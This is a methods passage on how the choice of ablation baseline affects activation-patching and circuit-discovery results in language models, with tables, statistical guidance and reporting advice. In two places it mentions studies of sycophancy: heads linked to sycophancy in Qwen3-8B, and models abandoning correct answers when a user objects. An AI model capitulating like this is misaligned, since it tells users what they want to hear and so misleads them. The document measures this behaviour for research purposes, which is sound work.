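In another of Kim's tests, changing the baseline preserved the general conclusion but changed how the models ranked. Kim prevented the prediction stream from using any state beyond the nearest 64 positions, either by masking the distant states or by replacing them with an average. Both interventions raised the loss in all four main models with separate weights, so distant context matters in each. However, the model with the largest increase under masking (0.40 nats) had the smallest under mean replacement (0.34), and the model with the smallest increase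 under masking (0.32) had the largest under mean replacement (0.63).

The choice of baseline sometimes changes the effect size less than the choice of training run does. In one design, intervening on the last state layer gave effect sizes of 2.26 in one training run and 0.56 in another with a zero baseline, and 2.38 and 0.71 in the same runs with a mean baseline.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, used the difference between scores from two baselines as a measurement. They studied factual recall in GPT-2 small, treating each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers as one component. They replaced a component's output at the prompt's last token with either its output on another prompt or zero. They scored each replacement by the average squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the original logit difference. Their *contrast* is the score for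 the other prompt's value minus the score for zero. A positive contrast means that wrong information does more harm than no information, which they take as a sign that the component carries content for the task.

They then used the mean in place of zero:

| Component | Score, other prompt | Contrast with zero | Contrast with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer | 0.170 | +0.092 | +0.067 |
| Attention in layer 9 | 0.038 | +0.029 | +0.011 |

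Both contrasts stayed positive, and the first MLP had the largest effect under mean ablation, as it did when the replacement came from another prompt. However, the agreement in sign is a weaker test than it seems. Guo and colleagues derive that the contrast with zero is approximately

(C − N) / (2 × variance of the original logit difference)

where C is the variance of the component's contribution to the output and N is the square of its average contribution. This is the earlier linear model of a single component, with C in place of v and N in place of m². With mean ablation N disappears, so the contrast is proportional to C, which cannot be negative. In a linear network, every component would therefore pass.

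The IOI task is a harder test. The first MLP has a contrast of −0.122 with a zero baseline, and the linear model predicts that a mean baseline would make it positive. Guo and colleagues report that the signs stayed the same on this task too, which suggests that the linear model doesn't describe this component well.

The factual-recall scores also conflict with the linear model. Guo and colleagues say the contrasts shrank because mean ablation is gentler than zero ablation, but a gentler ablation would have made them larger. Subtracting the contrasts from the scores in the table gives 0.078 for zero ablation and 0.103 for mean ablation in the first MLP, and 0.009 and 0.027 respectively in attention layer 9. Mean ablation was therefore harsher, which is impossible if the output depends on the component through one fixed linear map.

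One apparent failure in the paper probably comes from the metric. Guo and colleagues report that the first MLP ranks only ninth of 24 under zero ablation, but their squared score ranks it first under that baseline too. In a related pruning test, they ranked components under zero ablation by the average fall in the logit difference. If the ninth place comes from that measure, rises in the logit difference on some prompts would have cancelled falls on others, which cannot happen when the changes are squared.

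### Effects that vanish

The clearest failure comes from an experiment on Gemma-2-2B. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12, found a feature that responds to repeated words, and ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time to find which one activates it.

| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
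| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Head 3 seems to drive the feature under zero ablation, but under mean ablation no head lowers the feature, and the largest change comes from a head that had no effect under zero ablation. The researcher had half-drafted an account of a circuit with one head and one feature before trying mean ablation. The experiment covers one model and one layer, and the researcher warns against relying on the exact effect sizes.

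The author attributes the conflict to zero being out of distribution, but the cause may be simpler. Suppose the feature's activity is the head's contribution A plus terms that don't depend on the head. Replacing A with its mean raises the feature on some prompts and lowers it on others, but the average change over all the prompts is zero, even if A carries all the information about repetition. Zero ablation lowers the average by the mean of A, even if A carries no information. In this linear case, neither column could show whether head 3 passes information about repeated words to the feature. The small increases under mean ablation must come from something nonlinear, such as the threshold below which the feature switches off.

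Another feature in the same layer responds to parallel phrasing. Ablating head 6 lowered its activation by about 30% with either of the same two baselines. A threshold could also explain this result, if the head's average output is too weak to switch the feature on.

Small advantages can also disappear when the baseline changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using tokens from different frequency bands. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, so the researchers tested whether each circuit worked better on its own band. An advantage was significant under resampling but not under mean ablation, and it vanished or reversed under zero ablation. The smallest advantage the test could reliably detect was 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The researchers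 conclude that there is no reliable evidence of specialisation. Repeated searches within the same band also produced different circuits, so the location of a circuit can change even when the baseline stays the same.

### The cases side by side

A dash means that the comparison did not test the claim or gives no clear answer.

| Case | Baselines compared | Change in size | Sign | Ordering | Location |
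|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Janson: components on the IOI task | Zero, mean, resample, counterfactual, optimal | Ninefold between zero and optimal | – | Partly held: rank correlations with counterfactual of 0.59 to 0.91 | – |
| IOI circuits | Mean, resample | 0.956 against 0.644 for the 26-head circuit | – | Changed between circuits | – |
| Compiled model | Zero, resample | One connection's effect disappears | – | – | Changed |
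| Python documentation circuits | Counterfactual, mean | Accuracy of 0.00 under mean in two models, 0.92 in a third | – | – | – |
| Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL | Noise, token replacement | Peak two to five times as high with noise | – | Changed between tokens, by logit difference | Peak across layers no longer stood out |
| Attention heads on the IOI task | Noise, token replacement | Recovery of 0.49 against 1.04 | Changed for one head | – | Mostly held: seven heads in common |
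| Language-switching trigger | Noise, neutral words | 1% against 47% at layer 3 | Held | – | Held for the last token, not for the early layers |
| MLP direction on the IOI task | One direction, whole layer | 46.7% fall against 8% rise | Changed | – | Changed |
| MambaVision blocks | Mean, resample | – | – | Held: rank correlation 0.96 | – |
| Sycophancy heads in Qwen3-8B | Mean, zero | 0 against 61 points | Effect absent under mean | – | – |
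| Han and colleagues: four domains | Counterfactual, mean, zero | 2.3 to 8.3 times | Held | Changed | – |
| Li and Subramani: neuron circuits | Zero, mean | 29.4 against 36.1 points | Held | Held between models | – |
| Li and Subramani: heads and MLPs | Zero, mean | 0.7 against 1.6 points | Changed in one of five models | Changed between models | – |
| Kim: layers of two streams | Zero, mean | 3.45 against 0.80, and 4.59 against 8.33 | – | Mostly held: average rank correlations of 0.86 to 1.00 | – |
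| Guo and colleagues: factual recall | Zero, mean | Contrast of 0.092 against 0.067 | Held | Held for the two main components | Held for the top component |
| One feature in Gemma-2-2B | Zero, mean | −57% against +7% | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Makou and colleagues: frequency bands | Resample, mean, zero | – | Advantage vanished or reversed under zero | – | – |

### Why well-separated effects keep their order

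Simple arithmetic explains much of the table. Suppose a new baseline multiplies each component's effect by a positive factor between a and b, which can differ between components. If one component's original effect was more than b/a times another's, it will still be larger under the new baseline, even if it is multiplied by a and the other by b.

The domain results provide an example. Changing from counterfactual to zero ablation multiplied the damage within a domain by between 0.19 (formal reasoning) and 0.43 (language), so b/a was 2.3. Under counterfactual ablation, the damage in formal reasoning was only 1.7 times that in language, and zero ablation reversed their order. The damage in language was 3.5 times that in social reasoning under counterfactual ablation, and it remained larger under zero ablation. For the change from counterfactual to mean ablation, b/a was 2.8. The damage in physical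 reasoning went from 2.7 times that in social reasoning to slightly below it.

This rule also holds for nonlinear networks, but researchers can learn the factors only by running both baselines. It does explain why a large lead is more likely to survive a change of baseline. Guo and colleagues also took replacement values from a random factual prompt, an IOI prompt and Gaussian noise. Across all six replacements they tried, the first MLP's effect was 2.4 to 8.7 times that of attention layer 9.

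Similarly, an effect keeps its sign if it is larger in magnitude than the shift caused by the new baseline. In the specificity results, mean ablation moved one neuron gap by 12.3 points without changing its sign, because the gap had started at 19.9. Another gap, which had started at −0.6, changed sign after a shift of only 3.5 points.

### Conditions that rest on a model or a few observations

In the linear model with a squared loss, mean ablation and resampling always agree on the order. Two further conditions follow from that model:

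- If all components have equal squared averages, zero ablation adds the same amount to every effect and leaves the mean-ablation order unchanged.
- If two constant baselines both lie close to each component's average, they give nearly the same effects.

The evidence from real networks is mixed. On the IOI task, zero ablation agreed least with counterfactual ablation, as expected if offsets differ between components, but Li and Janson didn't compare components grouped by offset size. The close agreement between mean ablation and resampling in MambaVision fits the model, but the results for IOI circuits don't, probably because ablating almost everything outside a circuit takes the network far from the linear case. Using natural activity doesn't guarantee agreement either, because natural values can still cause spoofing.

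The warning about early layers is based only on observation. The trigger's recovery at layer 3 depended heavily on the corruption, and the head whose sign changed under noise is in GPT-2 small's first layer. A plausible reason is that every later layer processes an early change, which gives nonlinear effects more chances to build up. But in Kim's models, the first state layer's effect size changed greatly while the overall ranking stayed similar. An early position therefore seems to be a better warning that the effect size will change with the baseline than that the ranking will.

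The argument about components with backups is based on a hypothetical spare module in *Causal scrubbing*. GPT-2 small has backup heads on the IOI task, but none of the comparisons in the table separates their influence from other causes. The evidence about single features is even weaker because it comes from only two features in the same layer of the same model. The pattern held for one and failed for the other.

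### How publication shapes the sample

These cases don't show how often patterns survive a change of baseline. In the four studies whose main findings held, the second baseline appears in an appendix or supplement, as a check on a result the researchers already had. A researcher whose result fails such a check may revise the claim or drop the project, and readers never see the failure. The Gemma-2-2B experiment is public because its author chose to describe the near miss.

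Papers about methods probably distort the sample the other way. Li and Janson, Miller and colleagues, and Zhang and Nanda set out to compare ways of intervening, and a disagreement is more interesting to report than a match. Several of them also used the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so their findings are not independent evidence about networks in general.

Authors also choose which claim to test under a different baseline, and in which model. Han and colleagues tested whether damage was greater within a domain than across domains, and that claim held. The order of the domains changed, but it was not part of their argument. They compared the three baselines in only one of their six models. In the main experiment, that model's damage within a domain was 11.4 times its damage across domains, the second-highest ratio of the six. Mistral-Small-24B had the lowest ratio, 6.1, so changing the baseline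 there would have been a harder test.

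## How to design and report a check across baselines

Researchers who choose a second baseline after seeing their results can pick the baseline, claim, and model most likely to pass the check. Deciding on all three in advance removes much of that freedom. The claim should be decided first, because it determines which baselines are relevant, and the baselines determine which controls the study needs.

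### State the contrast

A claim about a head should specify what the head's normal state is compared with, because that determines which baseline to use. "This head matters" is too vague to test because it leaves out the comparison. "The model favours the right name less when this head passes on a different name" includes it, and should be tested with counterfactual ablation. A claim about how well the model could do without the head should be tested with optimal ablation, and a claim that includes the head's fixed average output with zero ablation. The researcher should also write down whether the claim concerns sign, ordering, location or size, and what result would count against it.

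Researchers disagree about which baseline should be the default. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps whenever possible, and noise only when no comparable word with the same number of tokens exists. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer altered prompts to zero or mean ablation in most situations, because the researcher can change one detail and keep the rest. Li and Janson favour the optimal constant. They object that researchers must write altered prompts by hand for each task, which may be impossible for some behaviours. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform, but don't prescribe a single ablation.

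Much of this conflict disappears once the question is clear. A word swap traces a chosen difference between two prompts, while an optimal constant estimates what the model loses without a component. But sometimes two baselines fit the question equally well, as mean and resample ablation over the same sentences often do. Even a precise description of each doesn't settle the choice then, so it is best to run both.

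### Choose baselines with different faults

Two baselines that share a fault can agree and both be wrong.

| Fault | Baselines that have it |
|---|---|
| Removes an average output that later layers rely on | Zero |
| May insert a value that the component never produces | Zero, mean, optimal |
| Inserts specific information from another prompt | Resample, counterfactual |
| Keeps whatever all the task's prompts have in common | Mean, resample and counterfactual, when the replacements come from the same task |
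| May do part of the component's job, because the constant is fitted to the task | Optimal |

A minimal check uses one constant baseline, such as mean ablation, and one natural baseline, such as counterfactual ablation. An effect that appears under both is unlikely to come only from an unnatural constant or only from inserting a wrong name. Both can still miss a component that makes the model predict a name rather than another kind of word, so a claim about such a component needs a third baseline, such as zero or a mean over ordinary text. If the claim is about effect size, optimal ablation also helps because it estimates the least damage that any total ablation can do.

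Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend varying the strength of an intervention as well. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small at nine noise levels from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at levels near 0.2. A sweep like this shows whether a result depends on one noise level, but it doesn't replace a second baseline, because the problems with using noise as a baseline remain at every level.

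### Change only the baseline

The prompts, metric, components, token positions and code should stay the same while the baseline varies. Otherwise the researcher can't tell what caused a difference. Using the same prompts also lets the researcher compare baselines prompt by prompt.

A result from Méloux and colleagues shows how easily two causes can be confused. They searched for a Greater-Than circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with several settings and measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Their reference circuit, found with mean ablation, had 28 edges. The last column below follows from the circuit sizes and overlaps they report.

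| Change from the reference settings | Edges | Overlap with reference | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered-prompt activity instead of the mean | 16 | 0.571 | 16 of 28 |
| Separate mean for each token position | 33 | 0.298 | 14 of 47 |
| Altered-prompt activity, and scores combined by median instead of sum | 10 | 0.086 | 3 of 35 |

The overlap of 0.086 that Méloux and colleagues highlight reflects two changes, a different baseline and a switch to the median. Changing the baseline alone gave a smaller circuit that lay entirely inside the reference circuit, so most of the disagreement appeared only with the switch to the median. How the mean was calculated also mattered more than the choice between a mean and an altered prompt.

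The wording of the prompts needs the same care. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where GPT-2 small chooses a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues report a much higher average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, but they didn't paraphrase the prompts for the verb task.

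Pooling prompts from different templates can hide differences between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a circuit can have high faithfulness even when it combines distinct mechanisms for different examples. Researchers should therefore compare baselines within each template before averaging across templates.

### Select on one set of prompts and measure on another

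The largest effects in a sample are partly due to chance. Selecting heads on one half of the examples and measuring them on the other, as Huang does, guards against this. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow variations between prompts, which help show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they suggest a wide range of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis covers.

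Selecting components by their effects under one baseline favors that baseline in the comparison, even if the effects are then measured on new prompts. For example, a head with a large average output will rank highly under zero ablation on any sample of prompts. The remedy is to select components separately under each baseline and then measure every selected component under all of them. Selecting five heads under each of four baselines gives at most 20 heads to measure. The measurements should also include some components that weren't selected under any baseline, to show how large an ordinary effect is.

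### Run both directions and add controls

Noising and denoising test different things, and redundancy affects them differently. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so noising would show only about 30% of it. In a denoising experiment, the researcher should vary the corrupted prompt, for example by testing both a word swap and added noise. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to future work.

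For a whole circuit, Miller and colleagues distinguish four tests:

| Run | Activity replaced | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit | The model fails |
| Clean | Everything else | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | The circuit | The model succeeds again |
| Corrupted | Everything else | The model still fails |

The second and third tests both check whether the circuit is sufficient, but replacing everything outside the circuit in a clean run can be stricter because it can block connections outside the circuit. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run lets clean information travel onward through those connections.

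Each baseline needs its own matched controls, because the size of the change depends on what replaces the original activation. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned comparisons with controls into formal tests. To check whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges, they add a random path to it, remove one of the added edges and record how much the score changes. Repeating this gives a distribution of score changes for edges that presumably do nothing. An edge the circuit needs should change the score more than about 90% of these edges do.

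Of six published circuits tested, the two from compiled models passed all three of the strictest tests, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A circuit can therefore be more faithful than random circuits and still include many edges it doesn't need.

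Even these controls depended on the baseline. Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they used word swaps, but not when they used zero ablation. This may be because replacing all of the model's activity with activity from an altered prompt produces its normal run on that prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's activity mixes two runs.

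The last measurement to add is the distance between the altered states and natural ones, calculated the same way for every baseline. A large distance is a reason to look for newly active pathways, but it doesn't invalidate the result by itself.

### Find out how stable the result is under one baseline

Before attributing a different result to a change of baseline, a researcher needs to know how much the result varies when the baseline stays the same. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation with a *bootstrap*. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.561.

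They tentatively suggest that researchers use at least 100 bootstrapped datasets and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Their typical circuit does not meet this standard. Bootstrapping may make circuits look less stable than they are, since each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. Circuits from freshly generated datasets had an average overlap of 0.790.

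They trace part of the instability to individual edges. When they measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But a search uses a cutoff to include or exclude edges, and if many edges have scores close to that cutoff, small errors can change which ones are included.

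Better estimates help somewhat. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and weights the gradient at each step equally. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead weight each gradient by how much the edge's activity changed during that step. When they searched four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, their method gave overlaps at least about as high as EAP-IG's.

### Compare order, membership, sign and size

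No single number covers all the ways in which two baselines can disagree.

The rank correlation between effect sizes under two baselines needs a confidence interval. The researcher can draw prompts with replacement, use the same draw for both baselines, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting correlations form the interval. If several examples come from one question or template, the researcher should draw whole questions or templates instead, because examples that share one are not independent.

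A correlation over all components can be high even if the few that matter differ between baselines, so the researcher should also compare the top of each list. Two top-ten lists that share eight components have a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67. They need to share nine to pass 0.8. Two random top-ten lists from 144 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

The useful measure of sign agreement is the share of components whose effects have the same sign under both baselines, counting only components whose effects are clearly different from zero. Otherwise, dozens of negligible components with random signs can dominate the result.

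Reporting the smallest and largest effect sizes shows how much the effect varies across baselines. An average is harder to interpret because each baseline defines a different contrast.

A result can be statistically significant under one baseline and not under another even when the two estimates are compatible. The same problem arises when comparing models. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied why language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Removing a direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the rate at which it did this by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 8.3. In a smaller model, removing a direction that had failed their validation test lowered the rate by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. They read this as no effect, but the interval includes the 4.8-point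 fall estimated for the larger model. To show that two effects differ, a researcher has to calculate an interval for the difference between them.

### Three heads under four baselines

In this invented example, the intact model has an average logit difference of 4.0 on 200 held-out prompts. Each entry is the average fall in the logit difference, with a 95% margin of error, when the researcher replaces one head. A negative entry means the logit difference rose. For simplicity, all three heads have the same matched control.

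| | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1.50 ± 0.12 | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 2.40 ± 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
| Head 2 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.35 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.06 |
| Head 3 | 1.10 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | −0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| Matched control, 95th percentile | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

| Sentence | Supported? |
|---|---|
| "Replacing head 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.60 to 2.40, depending on the baseline." | Yes |
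| "Head 1 had the largest effect of the three heads under all four baselines." | Yes |
| "Replacing head 2 lowered the logit difference under all four baselines, but the fall exceeded the matched control under only three." | Yes |
| "Head 3 matters more than head 2." | No. Only zero ablation gives this order. |
| "Head 3 helps the model choose the right answer." | No. The effect changes sign under counterfactual ablation. |
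| "Head 1 accounts for 60% of the model's performance." | No. This is the largest of four figures, and the smallest is 15%. The effects of separate heads also need not add up to the whole. |
| "Head 1 is sufficient for the task." | No. Every entry comes from replacing activity in a clean run, which tests necessity. |
| "Mean and counterfactual ablation agree, with a rank correlation of 1." | True but nearly worthless. Three heads have only six possible orders, so two random orders match one time in six. |

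Head 3 still belongs in the paper, and an accurate sentence about it would be "Zeroing head 3's output lowered the logit difference by 1.10, but replacing it with the head's output on the altered prompt raised the difference by 0.30." The much smaller effect under mean ablation suggests that later layers rely on the head's average output, which the researcher could test by restoring only that average.

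The margins of error describe how much each average might change with another sample of prompts, not with another baseline. Head 3's effect is 0.70 larger than head 2's under zero ablation and 0.80 smaller under counterfactual ablation, so the overlap of their margins under mean ablation doesn't show that the two heads matter about equally. With 20,000 prompts instead of 200, the margins would shrink to about a tenth of their size, but the gaps between the columns would stay roughly the same.

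### What to report

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping patching results in one large table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. For a check across baselines, each row should also record the baseline and the direction of patching. The paper itself needs to include:

- the exact replacement, including the dataset behind a mean, its size, and whether each token position has its own mean
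- effects in raw units next to any percentages
- the average and spread of the denominator, and the number of prompts on which it is close to zero or negative
- the order of averaging, either a ratio of averages or an average of ratios
- every baseline tried, including any that the researchers abandoned
- the range across baselines, not only the largest figure
- results on the worst prompts as well as the average, as Miller and colleagues recommend

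Wu, Tonin and Cevher show why the raw units and the denominator matter. They score a circuit on a single prompt by its *unfaithfulness*, which is 0 when the circuit changes the output exactly as much as the full model does:

unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the model's output)|

For one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges scored 0.267, but larger circuits scored as high as about 80. A score of 80 could arise, for example, if the model's preference for the right verb changed by 0.001 in probability and the circuit's changed by 0.081, a gap of only 8 percentage points. Across prompts, the worst scores tended to occur where the model's own change was close to zero, and the raw gaps there tended to be smaller than elsewhere.

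They conclude that this variation between prompts is largely harmless, whereas Miller and colleagues treat it as a sign that a circuit matches the model only on average. Raw gaps can show which view is right for a particular circuit. If the gaps are small on the prompts with extreme percentages, the denominator is causing the extremes, but if they are large on many ordinary prompts, the circuit behaves differently from the model.

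### Many baselines give many chances to pick a result

Psychologists face a similar problem because there are many defensible ways to process data. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running an analysis on every data set that reasonable choices about excluding, transforming and coding the raw data could produce. Its example was a study of fertility, religiosity and political attitudes, where relying on a single processed data set could mislead. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) points out that standard errors don't reflect the variability these choices create.

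Simonsohn and colleagues propose a method in which researchers list the analyses that are justified, valid and not redundant, plot all the results to see which decisions matter, and then test the whole set together. They applied it to three published findings about racial discrimination and the names of hurricanes, and found that one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

The requirement to leave out redundant analyses applies well to baselines, since results from five kinds of random noise are not five independent confirmations. Testing all the results together is harder to apply, because alternative analyses in psychology usually estimate the same quantity, while zero and counterfactual ablation measure different ones. Plotting the results for every baseline is still useful, but "significant in most baselines" has no clear meaning, because the count depends on how many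 baselines of each kind were included.

The risk of a false positive depends on whether the researcher requires an effect under just one baseline or under all of them. Suppose a component has no real effect, and each of four independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one test gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Tests under different baselines usually agree more than independent ones, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can still exceed 5%. If the researcher requires an effect under all four baselines, the chance of a false positive can't exceed 5%, but one badly chosen baseline can then hide a real effect.

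A researcher who wants to claim an effect under at least one baseline can correct for the number of tests. Shi and colleagues divide the significance threshold by the number of edges tested. A stricter threshold requires more control draws. With 1,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Dividing a threshold of 0.05 by 144 heads gives about 0.00035, which requires nearly 2,900 draws. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned up to 1,920 head positions and compared the best score with the best scores from data with shuffled labels. The same method would work across baselines if, for each control draw, the researcher recorded the largest standardised effect under any of them.

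Committing to a plan in advance also helps. Aamir and Bin Adil published their hypotheses, thresholds and order of experiments before collecting data, and later listed their deviations from the plan. They also reported that one of their predictions failed. Their plan protected them from choosing among results, but it didn't show whether those results depend on the baseline, because they removed directions only by setting the activity along them to zero. A plan for a check across baselines needs to name the baselines too. Researchers can still explore freely, as long as they confirm their findings on new prompts with a fixed list of baselines.

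### What the check costs

Checking single heads in a small model takes little compute. Huang's main run on GPT-2 small, including the ablation of all 144 heads, took 199 seconds on a ten-core processor without a graphics card, and the larger run with 500 examples per task took 429 seconds. A researcher who saves the effect for each prompt can compute bootstrap intervals for the effects of fixed components, and build random control sets like Huang's, without running the model again. Optimal ablation takes more compute because every component needs its own fitted constant. Counterfactual ablation takes more human effort because someone has to write and check the matched prompts.

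Exact scoring is less practical for edges. According to Méloux and colleagues, it takes two model runs per edge for each prompt. With the 32,491 edges that Li and Janson counted in GPT-2 small, 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs for one baseline. Gradient methods score all the edges with a few runs per prompt, but they add the estimation error described above.

In larger models, a researcher can use a gradient method to find candidate edges and then measure their effects exactly under every baseline. The researcher should also measure a random sample of the edges that the gradient method ranked low. Without this sample, the check can't detect low-ranked edges that gain an effect under a new baseline.
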